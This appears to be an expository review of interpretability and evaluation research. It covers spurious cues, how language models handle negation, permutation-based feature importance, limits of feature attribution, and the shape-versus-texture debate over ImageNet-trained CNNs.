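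Balancing single words does not force a model to learn what "not" means. As Schwartz and Stanovsky point out, a model could memorise the four phrases as pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs as well would prevent this, but the model could then learn nothing from the four phrases, because their labels depend only on the pair. More generally, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text leaves no information about the labels.

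Schwartz and Stanovsky also defend some of the correlations. Someone who asks who the president of the United States is, without naming a year or a television series, normally means the current president. A reader needs such default meanings when context is missing, and balanced data would stop a model from learning them. This is an argument for models that use the context when it is available and fall back on the default when it is not. Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggest letting models abstain or ask the user when the context is insufficient.

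### Predicting a label and affecting it

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies to Gardner and colleagues with a toy grammar for sentences such as "The pizza was not too greasy". Each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and a description. Only the verb phrase and the description affect the sentiment.

In this grammar, a word can predict the label without affecting it. If the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given sentence doesn't change its sentiment. Eisenstein considers this the kind of correlation to worry about, because reviewers elsewhere may have different tastes.

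A word can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. Suppose a positive review either uses a favourable description ("was delicious") or negates an unfavourable one, and a negative review either uses an unfavourable description or negates a favourable one. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of positive and negative reviews without negation. Negation alone doesn't predict the label when β₊ = β₋, and the description alone doesn't predict it when β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only when β₊ = β₋ = ½, and even then, changing either the negation or the description reverses the sentiment. The selector C in the three-cue switch is another example, because the output is 1 with probability ½ for every value of C.

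Ordinary habits of speech alone can upset this balance. Suppose people soften criticism by writing "not great", so that 20% of negative reviews contain a negation, compared with 5% of positive ones. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, 80% of the reviews with a negation are negative, even though nobody introduced a bias when collecting them. Eisenstein concludes that single words will be uninformative only in very rare circumstances, and that deciding which correlations are harmful requires knowledge of the task.

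Eisenstein also notes that neither criterion distinguishes the negation from the description. Intuitively, "delicious" carries the sentiment and "not" reverses it, but the labels depend on both words in exactly the same way. This is again the problem of identifying the gate, and Eisenstein suggests that looking at several tasks might solve it, because "not" matters in most tasks while "delicious" is informative about few.

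### Negation as a cue that a good model must use

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, divide suspicious cues into those that are irrelevant to the label and those that are necessary for it but not sufficient. They define necessity and sufficiency as probabilities about the true label, not a model's output. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example would lose its label if someone replaced the cue with something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to an example without the label would produce the label.

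A director's name in a film review has a low probability of being either necessary or sufficient for the label. Negation can be necessary without being sufficient. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts an earlier statement that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, but adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence rarely creates one. A good model's answer should therefore depend on "not", but the model is mistaken if it ignores the rest of the sentence.

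The formal definition doesn't quite capture this idea, because it covers only examples that don't already have the label. In the set of four phrases, "very good" is the only positive phrase without "not", and adding "not" makes it negative. The probability of sufficiency for a negative label is therefore 1, even though "not bad" is positive. A cue that always reverses the label counts as fully sufficient for both labels, the opposite of what Joshi and colleagues intend.

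Their main point still holds despite this problem, and the disagreement with Gardner and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Joshi and colleagues attribute to them the view that any reliance on a single feature is undesirable. But *Competency Problems* mostly objects to judging by one feature alone, which Joshi and colleagues also reject. The two groups still disagree about the word "spurious" and about what balanced data can achieve. A balanced test is useful for catching a model that relies only on "not", because such a model scores no better than chance. Passing the test requires using words in combination, so the test is no reason to make a model ignore "not".

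Necessary cues also need different tests from irrelevant ones. Researchers can test an irrelevant cue by changing it and checking that the answer stays the same. Changing "not" should usually change the answer, so they have to keep it and vary the context, and the result depends on which contexts they pick. Joshi and colleagues show this with word overlap, another cue that language models overuse. Two sentences with the same words often have the same meaning, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". They tested two models on high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

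| Model | Accuracy on HANS, a purpose-built test | Accuracy on similar pairs from the ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

HANS contains constructions that are rare in the training data, such as passives and sentences with "probably". A low score could therefore mean that the model relies on overlap regardless of context, or that it has not learned these constructions. More generally, testing within contexts shows where a model fails, but it may fail in a context because that context is difficult in other ways.

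The distinction also changes how to interpret a probe. Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of ten symbols. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two symbols matched, and the presence of the symbol "2" was irrelevant. In the other, the presence of "2" reversed the label. They varied how strongly "2" correlated with the label. When "2" was irrelevant, it became harder to read from the activations as the correlation weakened. When it reversed the label, it remained easy to read even with no correlation, because predicting the label still required it. So a cue that stays readable after the training data has been balanced may be a sign of correct use.

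Results on real sentences are mostly consistent with this. Overlap was at least as easy to read from RoBERTa-large after applying each of three methods for reducing its correlation with the label. The researchers also inserted exclamation marks as an irrelevant cue. One method made this cue much harder to read from the model, one made it slightly harder, and one made it slightly easier. Deleting overlap from the activations greatly reduced accuracy on the difficult pairs, while deleting the exclamation-mark cue reduced it little.

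### Negation in recent language models

Unlike the golf-ball readouts, language models learn to respond to negation without anyone imposing a rule. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested how well six open-weight models do this, using 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair, they compared the logits of two continuations, one correct with "not" and the other correct without it.

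The models chose the right continuation for 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, adding "not" shifted the difference between the two logits in the right direction, although often by too little to change the answer. The answers alone therefore make the models seem to ignore "not" about half of the time. For Llama-3.1, the two accuracies imply that "not" correctly reversed the answer in 46% to 51% of pairs, but it shifted the logit difference in the right direction in 97%.

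This is hard to explain if each word contributes a fixed amount to each logit. "Not" would then shift the difference between the "frog" and "mammal" logits by the same amount in "not an amphibian" and "not a mammal", and one of these shifts would be wrong. A model can get both right only if the effect of "not" depends on the word that follows. Zhou and colleagues made the same point about additive accounts and looked for the mechanism in two of the models. They found that the middle layers build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". To a lesser extent, these layers also suppress the original concept.

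They trace many of the wrong answers to attention in later layers, which promotes words associated with the concept whether or not it is negated. When they blocked the last token from attending to earlier words from a certain layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama-3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral. The higher figures use the best starting layer for each model, chosen on the same prompts, so they are somewhat optimistic. The models still answered about a third of the negated prompts incorrectly, so the late layers can't be the whole explanation.

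The weakness persists in newer models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, report that recent open and closed models repeat the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. They attribute this to a mechanism that suppresses the original answer, sometimes too weakly, without using it to determine what to exclude. Zhou and colleagues assign suppression a smaller role. The papers' different questions may explain some of this disagreement, because "not gas" leaves two obvious alternatives, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves almost anything.

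Yoon and colleagues also propose a training objective that requires a larger shift under negation when the model was more confident in its original answer. It reduced the number of repeated answers and harmed the models' general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did.

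## Changed to what? The comparison behind every measure of reliance

Testing whether a language model uses "not" is easy because a prompt with "not" has an obvious counterpart without it. Testing whether an image classifier uses a watery background is harder because there is no obvious replacement for the background. A researcher can use another lake, a beach, a forest or plain grey, and each may change the classifier's output by a different amount.

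Suppose that a classifier's waterbird logit exceeds its landbird logit by 7 for a photograph of a gull at sea. Pasting the gull onto a lake reduces this lead to 6.8, and pasting it onto a forest reduces it to 2.5. For the same network and photograph, the background's measured contribution depends on which backgrounds replace the original. If every replacement is a forest, the background contributes 7 − 2.5 = 4.5 to the lead. If half of the replacements are lakes and half are forests, the average lead after replacement is 4.65, so the background contributes 7 − 4.65 = 2.35.

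The comparison distribution consists of the values that replace a cue and their probabilities. Every measure of reliance has one, even if it is unstated. Flipping a yes-or-no cue puts all the probability on the opposite value. Blurring or masking part of a photograph puts all the probability on one artificial image. A gradient compares the cue's value with values almost identical to it.

### Model reliance

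The model reliance of Fisher and colleagues takes its replacements from the data. Draw two examples, 1 and 2, independently of each other. Keep the label and all the other cues of example 2, but give it the value that cue A has in example 1. The expected loss after this switch is

e_switch(f) = E[ L(f, (Y₂, A₁, B₂)) ],

where Y is the label, B stands for all the other cues, and L is the loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Model reliance divides this by the ordinary expected loss:

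MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f).

The switch leaves the overall frequency of each value of A unchanged but removes any connection between A and the label or the other cues. With n examples, Fisher and colleagues estimate the numerator by averaging over all n(n − 1) pairs of different examples. Leo Breiman's older method, introduced for random forests (models that average many decision trees), shuffles the values of A once, so its result depends partly on chance.

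The ratio is undefined when the ordinary loss is zero and can mislead when that loss is tiny. If scrambling a cue raises one model's error from 0.1% to 1.1% and another's from 20% to 21%, the ratios are 11 and 1.05, although both models make one extra mistake per hundred inputs. Fisher and colleagues note that many of their results also hold for the difference, e_switch − e_orig, which avoids both problems.

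In the two-cue example with balanced labels, scrambling A adds errors only on two combinations that never occur in the data. A quarter of the altered inputs are (1, 0) with label 0, and another quarter are (0, 1) with label 1.

A researcher could instead draw the new value of A from examples with the same label. Because A always equals the label in this data, the new value always matches the old one, so no input changes.

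| Source of the new value of A | A alone | B alone | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any example | ½ | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| An example with the same label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows the added error, which is zero in the second row even for "A alone", a model that uses only A. Drawing A from examples with the same value of B would also give zeros. Fisher and colleagues define a conditional version of model reliance along these lines, which measures reliance on information in a cue that the other cues can't supply. Zero is correct for that measure, since B supplies all the information in A, but it doesn't show whether changing A would change the output. When the cues are tied, a replacement can distinguish the four rules only if it creates combinations that never occur in the data.

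### Inputs that never occur

Those combinations are also the main objection to independent replacement. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contain practically no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations.

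Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features have the same weight, so they should be equally important. When all the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked them above the other three for forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. The ranking stayed correct for linear models.

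They explain this with a smaller example, in which only x₁ affects the outcome but x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Where there is data, a forest learns that only x₁ matters. There is almost no data where one feature is high and the other low, so each tree fills these corners with an average from a neighbouring region. Some trees extend a region along x₁ and others along x₂, so the forest's predictions in the corners depend on both. Shuffling x₂ moves many test points into the corners, so x₂ appears important. Predictions in the corners also vary widely from one trained neural network to the next.

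Hooker and Mentch judge importance by the weights in the equation that generated the data. The forest is a different function, and it does respond to x₂ in the corners. The importance score for x₂ therefore correctly describes how the forest behaves on shuffled inputs, and it would be misleading only if those inputs are irrelevant. Some certainly are, such as the examples in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A waterbird on land is relevant, because it can easily turn up later even though it may be missing from the training set.

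Conditional replacement avoids the corners by drawing the new value from its distribution given the other features. Hooker and Mentch's formulas for linear models show what this costs. For a feature with weight β, the average increase in squared error is

- 2β² · (variance of the feature) with independent replacement,
- 2β² · (variance that the other features can't predict) with conditional replacement.

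If the feature has a correlation of r with one other feature and is unrelated to the rest, the second quantity is 1 − r² times the first. This factor is 0.19 for a correlation of 0.9, about 0.02 for 0.99, and 0 for tied cues. The measured importance falls to zero even though the weight β, and therefore the model's response to the feature, stays the same. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this effect and suggest correcting for it or removing correlated features together.

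They also recommend removing or shuffling a feature and then training a new model. Fisher and colleagues call removing a feature and retraining "algorithm reliance", because it compares two models and doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. As with R-LOCO, a model trained without one of two redundant cues can use the other.

The choice also matters for real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it without retraining, and quite low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. The low rank shows that a new forest can do without temperature, perhaps by using the season, but not that the original forest didn't use it. The high rank may partly reflect the original forest's predictions for unrealistic cases created by shuffling, such as freezing days in July.

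### True to the model or true to the data

The opposite case comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). Its central example is the rule "A alone" with tied cues. Suppose we know only that B = 1 and want to predict the output. With conditional averaging, A must also be 1, so the expected output is 1. With independent averaging, A is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output is ½, the same as with no information. Conditional averaging therefore makes B look relevant to a function that ignores it. At A = B = 1, Shapley values based on conditional averages give ¼ to each cue, while those based on independent averages give ½ to A and 0 to B.

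Here the conditional measure credits a cue that the model doesn't use, which is the reverse of the error in the table, where a cue that the model used scored zero. Removing A loses nothing when B is known, but when neither is known, learning B is as useful as learning A, and a Shapley value averages over both situations. Conditional Shapley values also can't distinguish the four rules, because each cue gets ¼ under every rule.

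Janzing and colleagues defend independent replacement with a causal argument. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers entered into a program. Although seagulls and sea go together in the world, someone can set one of the program's inputs by hand and leave the others alone. The effect of that input is whatever then happens to the output. The other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among them.

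They support this with experiments on linear models, in which independent replacement recovered each feature's contribution more accurately. However, they defined the true contribution as the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what independent replacement gives for a linear model. The experiments therefore show how well each method computes this quantity, but they can't show that it is the right definition of contribution.

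Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the purpose determines whether to use independent replacement, which is true to the model, or conditional replacement, which is true to the data. Their example is a linear model that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but it got credit under conditional replacement because it correlates with features that were. A developer who asks what the model computes would call this a mistake, but an auditor might find it useful because a model can depend indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out.

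Independent replacement did better in one further experiment by Chen and colleagues, and conditional replacement did better in another. In the first, they ranked the features that contributed to each applicant's score in a model of loan defaults, then set the top features to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement. In the second, they simulated patients' responses to a drug as the sum of the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Conditional replacement found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the model did not use.

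The loan experiment is not entirely neutral, because it sets one feature to its average and leaves the rest alone, which is a form of independent replacement. A real applicant who earns more may also borrow less. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option for such cases, in which changing one feature also changes the features it affects in the real world. The method separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features.

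Some of the later disagreement is also about purpose. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* compares three ways of restricting shuffles to more realistic values and reports large improvements in finding the variables that generated the data. These improvements make the results truer to the data, but they don't show that restricted shuffles describe a given model better. Being true to the data also requires an accurate model, as *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) points out. Whether a particular network uses a cue is a question about the model, and Chen and colleagues recommend independent replacement for most such questions. Researchers must still decide which of the unrealistic inputs could plausibly occur.

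### Comparing inputs that share a label

Some cues are hard to replace. Dermatologists consider the symmetry of a skin lesion when they diagnose it, but nobody can make a lesion less symmetric without also changing its area, border or colours. Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, propose a test that leaves the images unchanged. They count a cue as relevant if the cue and the network's prediction are statistically dependent among inputs with the same true label.

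They demonstrated the idea with noisy pictures of a box or a cross. Seven small patterns appeared in every box and in no cross, so any one of them was enough to tell the classes apart. The network had only one small filter, so it could detect only one pattern, and the researchers could see which one by looking at the filter. Across all pictures, the strength of each pattern correlated almost perfectly with the output. Within a class, the patterns varied only because of the noise, and the output followed the noise in one pattern. The test correctly identified that pattern and rejected the other six.

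Reimers and colleagues then applied the test to published classifiers. For one that recognises 80 kinds of object in everyday photographs, an object's vertical position was relevant for 51 kinds and its horizontal position for 10. For a classifier of skin lesions, they found that symmetry was relevant to the score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, but found no such link for melanoma.

The test relies on the principle that two dependent quantities must have a causal link or a common cause. Reimers and colleagues assume that the true label is the only common cause of the cue and the prediction, so any dependence that remains once the label is fixed must come from the network's use of the cue.

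That assumption fails if an unused cue correlates with a used one within a class. Suppose a classifier gives every gull a waterbird score of 6 and every duck a 4, whatever the background. Gulls and ducks are equally common, 80% of gulls are at sea, and 80% of ducks are on ponds. Among waterbirds, the average score is then 0.8 · 6 + 0.2 · 4 = 5.6 at sea and 4.4 on ponds. The background would test as relevant, although changing it would never change the score.

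The result for vertical position may have a similar explanation. Objects higher up in a photograph are often further away and therefore smaller, and the same classifier's scores depended on the object's area for 73 of the 80 kinds. Comparing only objects of similar size would help rule this out, as comparing birds of the same species would in the gull example. Such comparisons require knowing which other cues matter.

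The test can also miss a cue that the network uses. With tied cues, A and B never vary among inputs with the same label, so the test finds no dependence for any of the four rules. The test doesn't replace anything, but it compares inputs only with others that have the same label, so it fails in the same way as replacement within a label.

### Moving an image along one feature

Another option is to create realistic new images in which one feature has changed. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (2024) does this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the data. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder G turns such a list back into an image. Because the decoder has learned to produce images like those in the data, small changes to z usually give another realistic image. Researchers call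 the set of realistic images the data manifold.

Let h be a formula that measures the feature in an image, such as the volume of a brain structure. The method moves z in the direction in which the feature changes fastest,

dz/dt = ±∇h(G(z)),

with the gradient taken with respect to z. It stops when the feature reaches a baseline value, in this case its average over the dataset. After this procedure, every test image has the same value of the feature, so the classifier can no longer use it to distinguish the images. The measure of reliance is the fall in accuracy. As a control, the experimenters also removed random features, each a weighted sum of pixels with random weights.

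| Task | Original accuracy | Feature removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removing random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes of ellipse that differ in aspect ratio | 0.872 | Aspect ratio | 0.494 | 0.786 |
| Alzheimer's disease from scans of the hippocampus | 0.821 | Volume | 0.530 | 0.816 |
| Six types of cell nucleus | 0.606 | Size | 0.449 | 0.524 |

In the first two tasks, removing the main feature reduced accuracy to close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the brain scans, removing the aspect ratio or the average brightness of the hippocampus hardly changed accuracy.

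The experimenters also removed volume without the autoencoder, by adjusting the pixels in the direction that changes the measured volume fastest. Accuracy then fell by only 5 percentage points, to 0.772, compared with 29 points when they used the autoencoder, even though both procedures aim for the same baseline volume. Adjusting pixels directly can alter the measured volume without making the image look like a smaller hippocampus, so the classifier may still find signs of the original volume.

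An image can look realistic even when more than one feature has changed. Removing the vertical position of the ellipses lowered accuracy to 0.750, slightly more than removing random features did, although position is unrelated to the classes. The classifier may have used position a little, or the procedure may have altered something else as well.

This problem is most severe when the cues are tied. Suppose the autoencoder was trained only on images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Changing the background from water to land while keeping the image similar to the training images then requires changing the bird as well. In the idealised case, removing the background by setting B to 0 turns every (1, 1) into (0, 0). All four rules then output 0 for images whose recorded label is still 1, so each rule has an added error of ½. This is the maximum, so "A alone" appears to rely heavily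 on a background that it ignores. Replacement within a label made the opposite error, giving zero for a cue that the model used.

### Changes in the output and losses of accuracy

Model reliance and the autoencoder method both measure a loss of accuracy, whereas the test by Reimers and colleagues uses only the network's predictions. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions even with the same comparison distribution. For example, a classifier that always follows the background could be tested on three collections of photographs. Labels and backgrounds are evenly split in each collection, but how often the background matches the label differs between collections.

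| Background matches label | Error before replacement | Error after independent replacement | Model reliance | Share of outputs that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | ½ |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | ½ |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.71 | ½ |

The classifier is the same in every row, and the background alone determines its answers. Yet the second row has a model reliance of 1, which would normally mean no reliance, and in the third row scrambling the background makes the classifier more accurate. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that values below 1 are hard to interpret. They mention earlier work by Datta and colleagues that measures how much the predictions change, whether or not the loss does. The last column is a measure of this kind.

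A shortcut is most likely to go unnoticed in the second case, because a developer who tests the classifier on balanced data will find that scrambling the background doesn't affect accuracy.

Measuring accuracy also requires a correct answer for the altered input. In model reliance, the altered example keeps its old label. If A is the bird's shape and a researcher replaces a gull's shape with a sparrow's, a good classifier should now answer "landbird", but this counts as an error under the old label. The added error of ½ under "A alone" then comes entirely from correct answers about the new bird. This is harmless if the aim is to measure reliance, but the added error is not a fault in the classifier.

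Loss of accuracy is useful for estimating what a hospital would lose if a measurement became unavailable or unreliable. Measuring the change in a classifier's output is a safer way to find out whether it uses a cue at all.

### What an attribution can't reveal

Many popular methods report a single number per feature, called an attribution, for one input at a time. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of these numbers can be useless for predicting how a model responds to changes near that input. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

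- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the output for this input and the average output over a baseline distribution.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.

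Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by income alone. An applicant who earns 30,000 gets a score of 0.4, and the baseline applicant, who earns 50,000, gets 0.6. Any complete method must give income an attribution of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Between those incomes, one model's score might rise steadily, while another's might fall until 33,000 and then climb to 0.6. The attribution is −0.2 for both models, so it doesn't show whether earning another 1,000 would raise the applicant's score.

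The general theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the model while one feature varies by at most δ around its current value. For example, the output might stay constant or change. The user sees only the attributions. Let specificity be the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity the probability of correctly detecting the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

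specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the attributions can guarantee anything better.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature varies continuously around its current value, and the baseline distribution includes values more than δ away. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The proof changes the model's behaviour only far from the input, until the attribution reaches any desired value.

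Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result about the worst case, so attributions could still be useful for the networks that training normally produces. To check this, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effects of small changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing, but the features were single pixels, which are much smaller than cues such as a background.

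The theorem doesn't cover linear models or yes-or-no cues. In a linear model, the attribution is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so the weight is easy to recover unless that difference is zero. Yes-or-no cues are exempt because a cue with only two values has no distant values at which the model could be changed. If a model has a single such cue, which is present with probability p, the attribution when it is present is (1 − p) · [f(1) − f(0)], so dividing by 1 − p gives the exact effect. With several cues, interactions can still hide the form of reliance, as the equal Shapley values for AND and OR show.

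Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, since they measure the model's response at the input itself, but they can fail for larger ones. Hooker and Mentch note that if a model's output jumps at a threshold far from all the observed data, its gradients will be small at every observed input. Similarly, a classifier's output might stay the same when the colour of the sea changes slightly but change when a forest replaces the sea.

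The most general way out is to change the feature many times and record the output. Suppose that the model's output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and that the user wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a range of δ. If the output differs by ε at one point in the range, it must also differ at the points nearby, so random trials are likely to find the effect. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n trials never give a false alarm and detect the effect with probability

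1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials have a 92% chance of success. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching an estimated 20,000 for ten pixels. These trials also need a comparison distribution, but here the user chooses it to match the question, such as whether a change of up to 5% in a watermark's pixels affects a diagnosis.

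Repeated trials test one trained model, and a different model with the same accuracy may respond differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete all at once.

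## Preference in conflict versus dependence under removal: the dispute over shape and texture

Researchers disagree about whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by shape or by texture, such as fur or tree bark. Between 2018 and 2026, four groups tested similar networks. Two concluded that texture matters more, one that shape matters more, and one that a standard ResNet-50 responds to both about equally. The groups used different tests, and some that reached seemingly opposed conclusions were asking different questions.

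### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Early evidence was mixed on whether networks rely on shape or texture. Pictures of what activates a network's later layers often show object parts such as wheels, which suggests that the network assembles shapes. But networks could also classify images with scrambled shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but lose its texture.

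In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes and line drawings. Four CNNs recognised these much less accurately than people did. However, CNNs often fail on images that look unlike their training data, so the missing texture may not have been the cause. The researchers therefore switched to a conflict test, with more natural-looking images whose shape and texture belong to different categories.

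They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, spread evenly over 16 categories such as cat, elephant, clock and bottle. An animal's texture was usually a patch of its skin or fur. For manufactured objects, they often used many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. All four networks classified every source image correctly. A style-transfer program, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, then combined the photographs and textures into 1,280 new images. The researchers excluded the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. ResNet-50's top answer for a cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant", at 64%.

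Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers converted the networks' answers to the same 16 categories. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

so answers that match neither cue don't count.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

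To find out where the texture bias came from, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. They concluded that the texture bias came from ImageNet and not from the network's design. Later papers often argue against an "inherent" texture bias, which this paper does not claim.

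### What a conflict ratio leaves out

Very different classifiers can have the same shape bias. Suppose there are only two categories, cat and elephant, and that half of the conflict images show a cat's shape with an elephant's texture and half show the reverse. The table shows the results of applying the AND and OR rules for two cues to these images.

| Rule | Cat shape, elephant texture | Elephant shape, cat texture | Shape bias |
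|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | cat | elephant | 100% |
| Texture alone | elephant | cat | 0% |
| "Cat" only if both cues indicate a cat (AND) | elephant | elephant | 50% |
| "Cat" if either cue indicates a cat (OR) | cat | cat | 50% |
| Coin toss | either | either | 50% on average |

The AND rule outputs "elephant" every time, and the OR rule outputs "cat" every time. Either output matches the texture of one kind of image and the shape of the other. A shape bias of 50% can therefore mean that the classifier needs both cues, that either cue is enough, or that it ignores the image.

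The 50% also depends on an even mix of the two kinds of image. If three quarters of the images had a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, and the rest had the reverse, the AND rule would choose the shape label 25% of the time and the OR rule 75%. The AND rule would seem to prefer texture and the OR rule shape, although both treat the two cues identically.

When the cues agree, as they do in ordinary images, the AND and OR classifiers are always right, while a coin toss is right half of the time. Removing one cue then distinguishes AND from OR.

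In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out the related problem that shape bias does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. In their hypothetical example, a network that names the shape's category in 8% of conflict images and the texture's category in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that names them in 80% and 20% of the images gets the same score, although it recognises each cue ten times as often.

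The ratio can also rise without any improvement in shape recognition, as long as texture recognition gets worse faster. Kim and colleagues observed something like this when they reduced the numerical precision of ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2. As precision fell, the networks showed a growing preference for shape in the conflict test. But their accuracy on ImageNet declined, as did their sensitivity to shape and to texture, which the researchers measured separately.

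An absolute measure of shape recognition can therefore differ considerably from shape bias, which is a ratio. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models on pairs of images that show different objects made from the same pieces in different arrangements. To score well, a model must recognise both objects, which requires using the arrangement. The correlation between this score and shape bias was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted images, which raises shape bias, had little or no effect on the score.

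Researchers still use the ratio to judge new methods. Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, treats texture bias as inherent to CNNs and reports reducing it from 55.1% to 29.7% in a ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues measured a texture bias of 77.9% for the same architecture, so the two studies' starting points differ by more than 20 percentage points. The reduction would be easier to interpret if it were reported as two accuracies, one for shape and one for texture.

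### Were the conflict images a fair contest?

Other objections concern the images themselves, and Burgert, Stoll and colleagues raise three of them in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, so there is more texture than shape for a network to detect. Finally, the icons people clicked on show the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

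Geirhos and colleagues had already run a control experiment with white backgrounds, in which they filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another. The CNNs' texture bias was weaker on these images, as one would expect if the textured backgrounds had contributed to it. The researchers caution that these images are harder to interpret because they don't separate shape from texture as clearly.

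To test whether people can recognise the cues at all, Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original conflict images. The participants identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. This difference could produce a shape bias even without a preference for shape. If people recognised each cue independently at these rates, named whichever one they recognised, and chose at random when they recognised both, their shape bias would be about 71%. Recognition could therefore explain part of the 95.9% shape bias that Geirhos and colleagues found, but probably not all of it. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and choose the texture's category, and the participants still showed a substantial shape bias.

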